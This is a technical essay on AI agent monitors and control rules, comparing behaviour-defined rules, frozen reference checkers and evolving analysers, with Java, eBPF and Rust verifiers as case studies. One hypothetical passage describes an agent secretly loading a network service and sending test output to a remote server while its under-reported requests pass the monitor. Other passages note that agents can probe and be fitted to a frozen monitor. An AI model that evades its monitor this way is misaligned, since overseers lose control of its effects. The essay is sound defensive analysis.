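The reply is to add a burden of proof to the rule, which determines what happens while an alarm is unresolved. For actions that have not yet happened, Alglave and Cousot put the burden on whoever wants the action accepted: "An unsettled obligation does not justify acceptance." They apply this even when the designer knows only some of the relevant facts and rules, in which case the designer supplies a lower bound of what is certainly accepted and an upper bound of everything that might be. A claim is established if it follows from the lower bound and its negation does not follow even from the upper bound. If a claim fails this test, the guard has no basis for acceptance and may refuse. But it must not report that the claim is false or that a check has failed, because the question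 is still open.

Under such a rule, the agent does not act while an alarm is unresolved, but the alarm is not a finding that the agent did anything wrong. Extending this distinction to penalties, which Alglave and Cousot's framework does not cover, would reverse the burden of proof. An operator would have to show that an action complies before the agent takes it, while anyone accusing the operator of a past violation would have to show that it occurred, and an alarm alone would not be enough. Someone would still have to specify what evidence can resolve an alarm and who examines it.

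A rule defined by behaviour and a rule defined by a particular monitor's verdict would give the same result for most actions, since in daily use an agent would do only what its monitor clears. They differ when someone has better evidence than the monitor. Under the behaviour-defined rule, an operator can use a second analyser, an additional sensor or a proof that a person has checked to meet the burden of showing that an action complies. That evidence is irrelevant under the monitor-defined rule, because doing what the monitor rejects is itself the violation.

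The burden of proof has a drawback. A guard that refuses everything is sound and never has to justify an acceptance, so an operator who fears penalties more than delays may be content with a very poor monitor. We can judge such refusals against the best sound guard, g\*, at least where someone can list the possible worlds. If g\* would accept and the installed guard refuses, the installed guard is using its information poorly. If g\* would also refuse, only further observations, or good reasons to exclude some possible worlds, could justify acceptance.

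A burden of proof works best where there is a definite fact that is hard to establish, such as whether a draft has changed or a number can overflow. Whether a message contains personal information is a harder case. Two people could read the whole message, know everything about its recipient, and still disagree about whether a nickname and a place of work count as personal information. More sensors and better proofs would not settle that disagreement. The burden of proof decides which side loses, but someone still has to define the rule more precisely.

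## Second view: a violation is whatever a fixed reference checker rejects

Under the second view, someone picks a monitor, freezes it, and writes a rule that defines a violation as whatever that monitor rejects. This definition settles disputes that the first view leaves open, such as the one over personal information. The frozen monitor is then a fixed reference checker and the rule is monitor-relative, though neither phrase is an established term.

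Under such a rule, an operator can run the checker on a planned action to learn in advance whether the action would be a violation. Inspectors who later run the same checker on the same input will get the same answer, so they can disagree only about what the input was. Because the checker never changes, it is also worth studying carefully. If it is small enough, people can prove that it works as described, which Anderson required of a reference monitor. A rule defined by behaviour cannot offer all of this in general, because by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide every case.

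The clearest examples come from programming language design. The argument here for extending the idea to AI agents relies on the analogy with Java, not on a working example from AI law or company policy.

### Definite assignment in Java

A Java programmer can declare a local variable without giving it a value. Reading the variable before it has one would be a mistake, so a behaviour-defined rule might be "never read a variable that has no value". Java's actual rule is stricter. Oracle's *Chapter 16. Definite Assignment*, part of the Java Language Specification, requires every Java compiler to apply a specified analysis and to reject a program unless the analysis shows that each local variable has a value before each use. An earlier edition, Oracle's *Java Language Specification Third Edition*, described this analysis as "a specific conservative flow analysis".

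The analysis follows the paths through a program but mostly ignores the values of expressions. In one of Oracle's examples, the program declares k without a value, sets n to 5, sets k to 3 if n is greater than 2, and then prints k. Since 5 is greater than 2, the program always prints 3. The analysis proceeds as follows:

1. After the declaration, k has no value.
2. The test "n > 2" could come out either way, because the analysis does not keep track of n.
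3. If the test is true, the program sets k to 3.
4. If the test is false, the program skips that instruction and k still has no value.
5. After the test, k counts as definitely assigned only if it has a value on both paths. It does not, so the compiler must report an error where the program prints k.

The path in step 4 never occurs. It is part of an over-approximation, like the zero in the interval [−1, 1]. If the rule is "never read a variable that has no value", the error is a false alarm. But Java's rule refers to the analysis, and the program does break it.

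The analysis makes an exception for constants. If the programmer declares that n can never change, the compiler must treat "n > 2" as a constant with the value "true", and the analysis ignores the path on which the test fails. Oracle also gives two programs that set k according to a flag and do the same thing, but the compiler must accept one and reject the other.

| How the program sets k before printing it | Verdict |
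|---|---|
| n is 5; if n > 2, set k to 3 | Rejected |
| The same, with n declared as a constant | Accepted |
| If the flag is true, set k to 3; otherwise set k to 4 | Accepted |
| If the flag is true, set k to 3; if the flag is false, set k to 4 | Rejected |

All four programs always give k a value before printing it. A programmer who knows the rules can work out each verdict by hand, even though the verdicts may look arbitrary.

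### Why a cleverer compiler may not accept the program

A compiler could easily determine that n is 5 in the first program. Many compilers already track such values to produce faster code. Oracle acknowledges that a compiler could in principle determine that the program always sets k, but still requires compilers to reject it.

If one company's compiler accepted more programs than the others, its users could publish code that nobody else could compile. Whether a text was a legal Java program would depend on which compiler the reader had, and perhaps on which release. Other companies would have to copy each improvement or lose users. A single prescribed analysis prevents this because a compiler may not reject a program over definite assignment if it passes the analysis, or accept one that fails it.

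A compiler that analyzes programs more thoroughly can still use the results to speed up the program or explain the error better. One detail in Oracle's rules for instructions such as "add 1 to k" only changes how many places in the code count as errors, not whether the compiler accepts the program. This can make the error report more useful.

The checker still rejects the program if the programmer proves that it always sets k, so the programmer has to rewrite it. This usually takes a few seconds. For instance, the programmer can set k to 0 at the start.

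### Bytecode verification

Java has a second specified check, which runs later and relies on fewer assumptions. Compilers translate Java programs into bytecode, a sequence of simple instructions, and store it in class files. A program called the Java virtual machine then runs the bytecode. *4.10 Verification of class Files*, a section of the virtual machine's specification, points out that a class file downloaded from the internet may come from an adversary instead of a trustworthy compiler. The virtual machine therefore checks the bytecode before running it.

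The check is for type safety, meaning that a program performs on each value only the operations its type permits. For example, a program must not be able to use an ordinary number as a reference to an object in memory. Much of Java's security depends on type safety.

Coglio (2003), in *Improving the official specification of Java bytecode verification*, distinguishes three sets of code. Acceptable code really satisfies the type-safety properties. Accepted code passes the verifier. Compiled code is what correct compilers produce. The sets have to be nested:

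compiled code ⊆ accepted code ⊆ acceptable code.

If the first inclusion fails, the virtual machine refuses to run legal Java programs, and if the second fails, it runs unsafe code. No algorithm can decide exactly which code is acceptable, and compiled code keeps changing as people write new compilers. Coglio concludes that the specification should define accepted code precisely and that every verifier should recognise exactly that set. The definition then works as a contract with compiler writers, who know that any code meeting it will run.

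Coglio criticised a specification written in English prose. The later edition in Oracle's *Chapter 4. The class File Format* states the rules as clauses in Prolog, a logic programming language. The checker must raise an error called VerifyError if and only if a class fails these rules. Even this definition is not completely formal, because it relies on 27 basic operations, such as extracting a class's list of methods, that the specification describes only in words.

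The newer check also moves some of the work to the compiler. The class file has to include a description of the types of its variables at the start of each straight run of instructions. The checker then confirms that the instructions fit the description, which is easier than working out the types itself. This helps keep the checker simple, because it does not have to go round a loop repeatedly until it reaches a fixpoint, as the analysers described earlier do.

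### Tool versions in aircraft certification

Aircraft certification offers a different lesson about freezing a checker. DO-178C is the main guidance for airborne software. DO-333 supplements it for formal methods such as abstract interpretation, and DO-330 covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is dependable enough for its use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises all three in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which describes an acceptable but not mandatory way to comply with the agency's regulations.

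Qualification does not carry over automatically to a new version of a tool. The FAA gives guidance for verification tools first qualified under the older DO-178B. If a tool needs only the lowest of five qualification levels, and the tool or its operating environment changes, the company should analyse the impact of the change. It should then reverify the tool under its old process or requalify it under DO-330. If a tool needs the next level up, the FAA recommends requalifying it under DO-330 even if nothing has changed. *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (Bhagat and Jingar, 2013) also explores using change impact analysis to reuse an already qualified tool.

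A change in the guidance does not by itself undo past approvals either. The FAA says that a company reusing old software without modification may still use the original approval as the basis, provided that the software has an acceptable service history and a high enough assurance level for the new use.

Even so, the tool's verdict does not define safe software. According to NASA, its project on DO-333 used abstract interpretation, among other methods, to produce evidence that could satisfy verification objectives in DO-178C, and those objectives exist independently of the tool. Avionics therefore supports the second view's practice of relying on an identified version and investigating any change, but it does not support defining violations by that version's output.

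Tool qualification also shows the burden of keeping a tool fixed. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* reports a study, run from 2014 to 2016, that was undertaken because such tools had rarely been qualified. The researchers simulated the process for CodeHawk, an abstract interpretation engine, and one other tool. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) investigates a way to reduce the burden. A model checker, which explores the possible states of a system, would write out a proof of its result, and a separate program would check the proof. The company would then qualify only the proof checker, so the larger tool could improve while the checker stayed fixed.

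### A fixed ceiling for a changing agent

An AI agent can save memories, acquire new tools and revise its own procedures while in use, so the agent that uses a permission may differ from the one that received it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to keep a boundary fixed while the agent changes.

When a user authorises an agent, the grant fixes a ceiling B, the set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant. For a coding agent, B might include editing files in one folder and running tests on the same machine. At any time the agent has some active authority P within the ceiling. P may shrink freely but grows only if the agent meets conditions in the grant, such as a record of passing tests. The monitor computes it as

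P = proposed authority ∩ B,

so no evidence of good performance can lift P above the ceiling. Only a new grant from the user can do that.

The grant also lists the kinds of change the agent can undergo while the grant stays in force. After any other change, such as a switch to a model from another provider, the monitor suspends the grant, even if everything the agent can do is still below the ceiling. It does so because the user approved a particular agent as well as a particular set of effects.

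The monitor sees only a summary of the agent's state. Zhang and Zhang show what the summary has to guarantee. Let S be the full state, including the agent's tools, memory and current task, and let a be an action. Req(a) is the set of effects that the monitor has verified as the request, and Eff(S, a) is the set of effects the action really has. The monitor's view is sufficient only if

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a).

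In other words, the request must over-approximate the action. The monitor admits the action only if Req(a) ⊆ P, and P never exceeds B, which gives

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B.

The user has therefore allowed every effect, however much the agent has changed. The result also requires that every protected effect go through the monitor, that the agent cannot alter the monitor, and that any helper agents stay within the user's ceilings.

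The first inclusion can fail when the monitor's view of the agent is outdated. Suppose the monitor has checked a coding agent that has no network tools, and the agent's software then loads a network service without notifying the monitor. The agent asks to run a test, which the grant allows, but it has set up the test runner to send its output to a remote server. The request lists only the local test and omits the network transmission, so the monitor applies its rule correctly and still admits the action. It will do so every time the agent asks, so the number of forbidden transmissions has no limit.

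To prevent this, the monitor could try to work out everything the agent might achieve by combining its permitted actions. Zhang and Zhang note that this is impossible in general, because the actions include running arbitrary programs. Their more detailed model uses an over-approximation, so the monitor will sometimes withdraw permission unnecessarily.

Zhang and Zhang report no experiments. They suggest that a first study measure how often old grants remain in force after a change, how often a changed agent has unauthorised effects, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users have to grant permission again. Until someone runs such a study, the proposal is a proof about an idealised monitor, and nobody knows how inconvenient a real one would be.

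The proposal's definition of a violation depends only partly on the monitor. Whether an effect lies under the ceiling is a fact about behaviour. But Zhang and Zhang also define a "continuity violation", which occurs when the system executes an action that fails the monitor's check, even if the action is harmless. It also occurs when the system acts while the monitor's view omits something the agent can do. The network transmissions are violations for this second reason, although the monitor passed every one.

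### Giving two inspectors the same input

A Java compiler can check definite assignment using only the program and the declarations it uses, but whether an agent's payment is a violation may depend on the time, the account balance, an approval that has since expired and the version of the policy. Two inspectors with identical checkers could still disagree if their records of these differed.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a specification from a Chinese security company, addresses this by making every such item an explicit input. The function that decides on an action takes the user's recorded intent, the exact final action, the evidence, the context, the time and two versioned policies. It returns a decision, a reason code and a derivation that a separate program can verify. The function must be deterministic and use only its inputs. The company built a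 small version for money transfers, and all 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks gave the specified results.

This makes a decision repeatable, which is most of what the second view needs, but it does not make the decision right. Wu and colleagues say their specification does not establish that the evidence is true or that the recorded intent is what the person wanted. They also leave open whether implementations by different developers would work together in practice. They do not propose that one monitor's verdict should define what counts as a violation.

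A language model could also give repeatable verdicts if its operators froze the weights, the instructions and the random choices used in generating text. People could run it in advance, but they could not work out its verdict by hand the way they can with definite assignment. It would also be far too large to verify in Anderson's sense. Freezing an AI monitor therefore ensures that inspectors agree on its verdicts, but it does not provide the other benefits of a small checker.

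### When the checker's imprecision becomes the rule

The obvious objection is that defining a violation as whatever the monitor rejects turns every false alarm into a violation. The program that always prints 3 is harmless, but it is illegal Java and will stay illegal no matter how much analysers improve.

In bytecode verification, a precaution for one method of checking became part of the definition of valid code. The specification that Coglio reviewed barred code from jumping backwards, as at the end of a loop, while certain storage locations held an object that the program had created but not yet initialised. The restriction was meant to stop the verifier from confusing objects created on different passes through the loop. Coglio argues that this confusion cannot arise, so the restriction was unnecessary. The specification nevertheless listed it among the conditions on valid code, as well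 as in the description of the algorithm.

Defenders can reply that the imprecision does little harm if the people subject to the rule can plan around it. Java programmers can add an `else` branch or an initial value. Compiler writers can generate only bytecode that the verifier accepts, and it hardly matters if the verifier rejects strange bytecode that no compiler would produce. This is a good reply for Java, where the checker and the programs it checks developed together.

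It is weaker for agents. When Oma's agent asks to mark a passport draft as ready, a guard without an edit observer will reject the request however the agent phrases it. If the rule names that guard, the agent has no compliant way to finish the task, and installing a better sensor does not help until someone amends the rule. Keeping the checker simple also has a drawback, because a simple checker accepts less. Coglio describes this trade-off for code verifiers, and warns that one built to accept as much code as possible is more likely than a simple, fast one to contain errors that attackers can exploit.

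Rules can also change between editions. Java class files carry a version number, which determines the checker used under Oracle's specification. Files from version 50.0 onwards must pass the newer check, while older files generally go through an older checker that infers the types itself. A new checker therefore doesn't have to reject old programs, but someone has to maintain both checkers.

The transition weakened the guarantee of a single answer. Some tools altered bytecode without updating its type descriptions, so valid code could fail the new check. For version 50.0 only, Oracle allowed a virtual machine to try the old check after the new one failed, as long as it did so every time. Two machines that both followed the specification could therefore give different verdicts on the same file. Oracle meant this to be temporary.

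### Bugs in a frozen checker

Accepting something dangerous is a more serious problem for this view than raising a false alarm. If a violation is whatever the checker rejects, then anything dangerous it accepts counts as compliant.

Coglio describes two bugs in virtual machines made by Sun, the company that created Java. Java identifies a class by both its name and the component that loaded it, so two different classes can share a name. In version 1.4 of Sun's development kit, the verifier could treat two such classes as one when it combined information from different paths through a program. In version 1.2, a program could break type safety by defining its own class under a name reserved for a system class. Sun fixed the second bug by forbidding such classes. The official specification discussed neither danger, so another company could have followed it carefully and made the same mistakes.

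We can call these bugs only because type safety has a meaning independent of the verifier's output. Under a strict monitor-relative rule, we couldn't call them bugs, because the malicious program complied simply by passing the verifier.

A rule can define violations by reference to a particular program or to a written specification. If the rule names version 1.2 of Sun's verifier, every coding error in that program becomes part of the rule. If it names a written analysis, a compiler that departs from the analysis is faulty, and other compilers can expose the fault by disagreeing with it. The specification itself can still contain errors; keeping it short and formal helps but does not remove them all. OpenJDK (2022), the open-source project that develops Java, proposed changes to address problems in the verification rules, including a corner case in the fallback for version 50.0. A draft from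 OpenJDK (2026) would add to the rules a list of fields that an object has not yet set. The reference checker is therefore fixed for each edition of the rules, but later editions can correct it.

Under this arrangement, a correction applies only to the future. Someone who relied on the old checker did not break the rule, just as a person does not break a law by doing something before it becomes illegal. This is fair to honest operators, who could not have known about the bug. It is much less attractive when the operator found and exploited the bug, or when someone was seriously injured as a result.

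A lawmaker could add a separate rule against causing the harm itself, so that passing the checker would be necessary but would not excuse the harm. I think that is the sensible choice for dangerous systems, but it gives up the claim that the checker defines every violation. Deciding to correct the checker is also a concession, because it requires a standard other than the checker's own verdicts.

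Agents make the problem worse because a monitor can clear harmful behaviour even when it has no bugs. The monitor in the hidden network service example followed its rule exactly. Zhang and Zhang exclude defects in the monitor's implementation, so their proof does not apply if the monitor is also faulty.

### Systems fitted to the checker

Anyone who can compute the checker's verdict in advance can also try variations until one passes, so predictability helps dishonest operators as well as honest ones. Training or repeated trial and error could fit an AI system to a fixed monitor even if nobody intended to cheat.

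Fitting a program to a sound checker does not endanger the checked property. A programmer who keeps editing until the compiler accepts the program ends up with one that never reads a local variable without a value. Compiler writers deliberately fit their output to the bytecode verifier, as Coglio's contract encourages them to do. The danger comes from programs that the checker wrongly accepts. An attacker who knows that the verifier trusts certain class names can write a class to exploit this, and has as much time as needed if the checker is frozen. The third objection therefore depends largely on the second, and on the possibility that the property was badly chosen.

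Zhang and Zhang offer a partial defence for agents. They assume that if an agent can produce the evidence that earns it more authority, it may eventually obtain everything below the ceiling. Passing tests can make the arrangement more reliable, but they do not tighten the security limit. A tighter limit has to depend on something the agent cannot produce itself, such as a person's signature or an evaluation run by someone else.

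Designers of a frozen monitor should likewise assume that an agent will find any gap that repeated attempts can reveal, and ask how much damage the agent could then do. Keeping the monitor secret would make the search harder, but operators could no longer compute its verdicts in advance, and being able to do so was a main reason for freezing it.

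## Third view: the standard should follow the best available analyser

Anyone who writes a frozen checker into a rule will probably have to correct it, as Java's maintainers have corrected the bytecode verifier. The third view therefore has the rule adopt the verdict of the best analyser available and switch whenever a better one appears. An action taken at time t complies exactly when V<sub>t</sub>, the version in force at that time, clears it.

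An analyser can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. The argument for this view is that once a better analyser can avoid either mistake, it is needless to keep refusing the safe action or accepting the risk. Under a moving standard, Oma's agent can finish the passport application as soon as someone installs the edit observer and the new guard takes effect, without waiting for anyone to amend the rule.

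The maintainers of the Linux kernel and the Rust programming language come closest to practising this view. Both groups let a conservative analyser decide which programs are acceptable, and both keep changing the analyser. Neither group presents this as a theory of violations, and applying it to AI agents is an extension of that practice.

### The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. A technology called eBPF lets users run their own small programs inside it, for example to filter network traffic or record performance. A faulty program could corrupt the whole machine, so a component of the kernel called the verifier analyses each program when a user tries to load it, and the kernel refuses to run any that fail. According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely and finishes on every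 input.

The verifier is an abstract interpreter that follows each path through the program. For every register, a small storage slot in the processor, it keeps intervals of possible values and a "tristate number", which records whether each bit is known to be 0, known to be 1 or unknown. If all it knows about a value is that it is a multiple of four, it can still record the last two bits as 0. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the verifier also tracks the possible values in each slot of the stack, the program's temporary memory. It does not track relations between registers, such as two registers always adding up to 800.

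Linux Plumbers Conference's *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025) traces the verifier to Linux 3.18, in 2014. For years afterwards, a program could have at most 4,096 instructions and could not jump backwards. A programmer who wanted a loop needed the compiler to write out its body once for every pass.

Linux 5.2, released in 2019, raised the limit to 1 million instructions for privileged users. The verifier also steps through at most 1 million instructions as it explores a program's paths. Linux 5.3 then allowed loops, as long as the verifier could follow every pass within that limit. A loop of 20 instructions that runs 1,000 times takes about 20,000 steps, well within the limit. If it runs 100,000 times, it takes about 2 million steps, and the verifier rejects the program even if the loop is harmless.

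The verifier saves steps by pruning, which means it stops exploring a path that reaches an instruction in a state covered by one it has already found safe. Version 5.3 began to track which numbers matter for safety, so differences in the others need not prevent pruning. Other changes have improved the ranges the verifier tracks. A Linux kernel change from June 2025 keeps track of a register's range when the program reverses the sign of its value, so a range of 0 to 255 becomes −255 to 0 instead of unknown.

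None of these changes altered what it means for a program to use memory safely or to finish. If a rule had named the 2014 verifier as its standard, every program with a loop would still violate it.

Developers have also had to make the verifier stricter. Linux 5.5, released in January 2020, included a new step that computed tighter bounds on a register after a program compared the register's lower 32 bits with another value. The step could produce a range that left out values the register might hold. This broke the basic requirement on abstract operations, F(γ(Y)) ⊆ γ(F♯(Y)), so the verifier could clear programs that accessed memory outside their bounds. Developers removed the step about two months later. The repaired verifier uses wider ranges, so it rejects more programs, including any safe ones that needed the tighter bounds.

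The faulty step was an attempt to make the verifier more precise, so the newest analyser is not always the best. After four years of applying automated verification to the verifier's tracking of values, Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) found that some abstract operations were unsound on their own, but that a later step shared by all the operations corrected their results. The analysis as a whole was safe in those cases, but a developer who changed the shared step without knowing this could have exposed the errors.

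Frequent changes also make the verifier harder to prove correct. The survey *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) found that nobody had comprehensively investigated whether the verifier's safety guarantees are sound, and attributed this to the number of features and the high rate of change in every kernel release. A frozen checker at least gives people time to finish verifying it.

### Rust's borrow checker

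Rust prevents many memory errors by controlling references, which let one part of a program use data that belongs to another. Creating a reference is called borrowing, and the compiler's borrow checker stops a program from changing data while a conflicting reference to it is in use. For example, adding an item to a list may move the list elsewhere in memory, leaving an old reference pointing to memory that no longer holds it.

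The original borrow checker worked out how long a reference lasts largely from the layout of the program's text. Rust Project's *RFC 2094*, the public design proposal for its replacement, gives an example that does the following:

1. It creates a list of the letters a, b and c.
2. It borrows the list and stores the reference in a variable called `slice`.
3. It passes `slice` to a function that capitalises the letters.
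4. It adds the letters d, e and f to the list, without using `slice` again.

The old checker treated the reference as lasting until the end of the block of code that contained `slice`. Step 4 falls inside that block, so the checker reported an error, although nothing could go wrong. The programmer could avoid this by putting steps 2 and 3 in a smaller block, a workaround the proposal calls "kind of artificial".

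The replacement uses non-lexical lifetimes (NLL). It follows the orders in which the program's instructions can run, instead of looking at blocks of text. A reference lasts only while the program may still use it. In the example, the reference ends with step 3, so the new checker accepts step 4.

The new checker also rejected some programs that the old one had wrongly accepted. The Rust Project's *Error code E0729* describes the old checker's soundness problems as "basically impossible to fix" and says the new checker fixes them. If the language had defined legal programs as those the old checker accepted, it would have kept both the false alarms and the wrongly accepted programs.

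### Phasing out programs that should never have passed

A sudden switch would have broken existing software, so the Rust developers used both checkers for a while. Matsakis (2019) explains in *Completing the transition to the new borrow checker* that the new checker ran first, and if it found an error, the compiler ran the old checker on the same program. If the old one also found an error, the programmer got an error message. Otherwise, the programmer got only a warning that a future version would reject the program.

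During this period the compiler accepted a program if either checker accepted it. The developers therefore knowingly let some unsound programs through to give programmers time to fix them. The Rust Blog's *nll by default* (2022) notes that this also limited the damage a bug in the new checker could do.

The new checker first came into general use with Rust 1.31 in December 2018. The remaining warnings became errors in Rust 1.40, a year later. Before making that change, the developers worked out which published packages would stop compiling and made sure that the widely used ones had newer versions that would pass. For example, a project that still depended on version 1.7.0 of the `url` package had to move to 1.7.2. The transition, including the removal of the last old code, ended with Rust 1.63 in August 2022.

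### Polonius and the meaning of "best available"

Polonius, the next borrow checker, accepts some safe programs that NLL still rejects. A common one looks up a key in a table, returns a reference to the value if there is one, and otherwise inserts a default value. NLL treats the table as borrowed for the rest of the function, even when the lookup found nothing. Polonius distinguishes between the two branches.

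Work on Polonius began in 2018, but the original version was too slow to release. The developers later designed a faster version, Polonius Alpha. In August 2026, they turned it on by default in Rust's nightly builds, which are daily test versions of the compiler, though users can turn it off. Huey (2026) announced the change in *Enabling the next iteration of the borrow checker on nightly* and gave the end of the year as the target for including Polonius Alpha in the stable compiler. It does not appear in the notes for Rust 1.100.0, released on November 12, 2026, as reproduced in Releasebot's *Rust Release Notes* (2026). The next stable version, 1.101.0, is due on December 24, according to releases.rs' *Rust Versions* (2026).

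Polonius shows why "the best available analyser" needs a definition. The original version accepts some programs that Alpha rejects, such as certain loops that walk along a linked list, and Alpha accepts some that the original rejects, so neither is strictly more precise. Speed matters too. Rust Project's *Stabilize and model Polonius Alpha* says that the developers will accept 10–20% slower compilation so that the compiler can accept more programs, and Huey reports a worst case of two to three times slower among packages that borrow heavily. A rule that followed the best analyser would have to state how much time and computing power the analyser may use. Otherwise an operator could fail to comply because someone else had a slower, more precise tool.

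Judging which analyser is "best" also requires a specification. The Rust developers can say that NLL improved on the old checker because both are supposed to prevent the same memory errors. Anyone who holds the third view therefore has to adopt the first view's specification as a target, and use the current checker to decide what people must do in the meantime.

### Rules for changing the standard

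A moving standard is fair only if people can tell which version applied to them. Every verdict therefore needs a version number and a date. For an AI monitor, a version would have to cover everything that can affect the verdict, including the model's weights and instructions, the policy, and the services that supply its observations. In the passport example, installing the edit observer changed the verdict even though the guard's decision rule stayed the same.

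People need notice mainly when a new version will reject something that the old one accepted. An upgrade that only removes false alarms can take effect immediately, because everyone who complied before still complies. It is surprisingly difficult, though, to determine whether a given upgrade does only this.

Rust Project's *RFC 1589* sets out a procedure for introducing stricter versions of the compiler. The developers first compile a large collection of published packages with the changed compiler to see what breaks. They open a public page to explain the change and how to fix affected code, and to invite objections. The compiler then issues warnings, normally for at least one six-week release cycle, before it issues errors. If fewer than ten published projects are affected, the developers may skip the warnings, though they should still offer fixes to those projects. If the consequences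 turn out worse than expected, they can withdraw the change.

Notice also has to reach the people who depend on someone else's work. The Rust Project's RFC 2834 describes how the compiler suppressed warnings about packages that a programmer had downloaded rather than written. A programmer could see no warnings and then find that the next version of the compiler could not build the project. A company that builds a service on another company's AI agent could be in the same position if only the agent's developer hears about changes to the monitor.

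The length of the warning period should depend on who could exploit the hole. A Rust programmer who gets a warning usually wants the program to work and has good reason to fix it. Someone who writes an eBPF program may be attacking the kernel, and a warning would not stop the attack, so the kernel developers repaired the 2020 bug without a warning period. For AI agents, a monitor's maintainers might allow a few weeks to fix a hole that leads to untidy records, but immediately close one that exposes customers' bank accounts.

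Actions cleared under an earlier version of the monitor need different treatment depending on whether they are finished. Rechecking a payment made last month can only reveal what happened, but a script that an agent runs every night is a continuing risk. The kernel checks an eBPF program when someone loads it, so a new verifier applies when the program is next loaded on an upgraded kernel. Rust's borrow checker does not affect the compiled output (Rust Blog, *Rust 1.63.0*, 2022), so programs already compiled keep running as before. A rule for agents could likewise let standing permissions last until a fixed date after each upgrade, and require the new monitor to clear them after that. If the upgrade closes a dangerous hole, the date could be the day of the upgrade.

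Finally, an operator should not face a penalty for an action that the checker in use at the time cleared. Otherwise nobody could rely on a clearance, since a later improvement to the checker might turn the cleared action into a violation. Operators would also have a reason to keep quiet about holes they found, because reporting one could get them punished for their own past actions. As with a frozen checker, a separate rule against the harm itself could deal with anyone who knowingly exploited a hole.

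The opposite case, in which an operator ignores a refusal and a later version shows that the action was harmless, is less obvious. The operator still broke the rule under the definition at the start of this section, because the version in force had refused. But the only harm was the unapproved risk, so a regulator could reasonably impose a smaller penalty than for an action that was dangerous.

### Proof-carrying code

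One compromise between freezing the checker and replacing it is to separate finding a proof from checking it, an approach Wagner and colleagues explored for aircraft tools. Finding a proof can take a lot of computation and ingenuity, but checking a finished one is much easier. The rule can therefore keep a small proof checker unchanged and let everyone improve the programs that search for proofs.

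George Necula set out the idea in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The computer that will run a program publishes a safety policy. The program's author supplies the program with a formal proof that it satisfies the policy. The receiving computer works out from the program what needs proving, checks the proof, and runs the program only if the proof is valid. It doesn't need to trust the author or the tool that found the proof. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still satisfies the policy.

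Sun and Su (2025) applied this to eBPF in *Prove It to the Kernel*, with the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF). The kernel's existing verifier still does most of the analysis. It requests a proof only when it fails to show that an operation is safe, and a program outside the kernel then tries to find one. If the proof is valid, the verifier uses the result to make its description of the program's state more precise, then continues. Sun and Su call this method proof-guided abstraction refinement.

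Cai and colleagues give an example in which a program records two lists of function calls, one after the other, in an 800-byte area of memory. The first list takes up u bytes, where u can be anything from 0 to 800. The program starts the second list at byte u and allows it at most 800 − u bytes, which is all the remaining space. The second list can therefore never go past the end, because

u + (800 − u) = 800.

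The verifier can't detect this. It represents the starting point and the permitted length as separate intervals, both [0, 800]. Adding them gives [0, 1600], so the verifier can't rule out that the second list reaches byte 1600, and it rejects the program.

Under BCF, the verifier turns the question into a formula instead. Let P describe what must be true for the program to reach this point, here that u is between 0 and 800. Let C be the safety condition, that the second list ends at or before byte 800. The kernel constructs

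P ∧ ¬C,

which says that the program reaches this point and the condition fails. If the formula is impossible to satisfy, the operation is safe. A general-purpose solver outside the kernel looks for a proof of this, which for the example runs as follows:

1. Suppose the second list ends after byte 800.
2. The list starts at byte u and has a length of at most 800 − u.
3. Its end is therefore at most u + (800 − u), which is 800.
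4. But 800 is not greater than 800, so the supposition is false.

The real proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The kernel checks the proof without repeating the search, and the verifier can then accept the program.

A related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, finds the proofs when the author compiles the program and stores them in the same file. According to Cai and colleagues, the two projects have shown that such proofs let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject. If the solver finds no proof for a particular program, the alarm remains unresolved.

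This arrangement avoids much of the trouble with transitions. A better solver can find proofs for more programs, but it can't invalidate a proof that the checker has already accepted. Someone who keeps the program and its proof can run the check again years later and get the same result, as long as the checker and what it has to check stay the same.

### Bugs in the proof checker

The proof checker has to be correct, because an attacker can supply everything else about the proof. BCF's checker is about 5,000 lines of C. When Cai and colleagues tried to describe it mathematically, they found 13 bugs. Some of its rules for rewriting formulas were wrong, it accepted some kinds of step without checking them, and some errors made the kernel access memory out of bounds. Even the valid proof in the 800-byte example contains a step that the checker did not check. Cai and colleagues showed that a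 forged proof could get an unsafe program accepted.

Keel is a replacement for BCF's checker. Its developers proved with the proof assistant Lean that it accepts a proof only if the formula is impossible to satisfy. They also proved that its C code does not misuse memory and that its running time grows at most linearly with the size of the input. On 1,891 test proofs, Keel accepted everything that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid proofs that BCF's checker had rejected, and it rejected the forged ones. Even with the stronger guarantee, it was 1.3 times as fast overall as BCF's checker.

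Keel stores its algebraic rewriting rules in a table. Adding a rule requires a proof that the rule is correct, but nobody has to verify the rest of the checker again. This lets a fixed checker accept new kinds of step and keep its guarantee.

The ordinary eBPF verifier must be trusted as well as Keel, because it constructs the formula that the proof refutes. If that formula describes the program wrongly, Keel may correctly check a proof of the wrong statement. Other designs rely less on the existing verifier. Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) describes Exoverifier, which produces general proofs based on a formal description of eBPF itself. Hamza and Zavalia (2025), in *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*, propose a system where only the proof checker has to run in a secure environment. BCF gives up some of this independence to keep using the kernel's fast analysis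 for the easy cases.

### Proofs written by AI

Finding the proofs is the laborious part of proof-carrying code. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream, and points out that if verification becomes much cheaper, people can afford to verify much more software.

A proof that is easy to produce still covers only what its theorem states. Suppose an AI system proves that single-threaded test programs built from some library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program could satisfy the theorem while computing the wrong answer.

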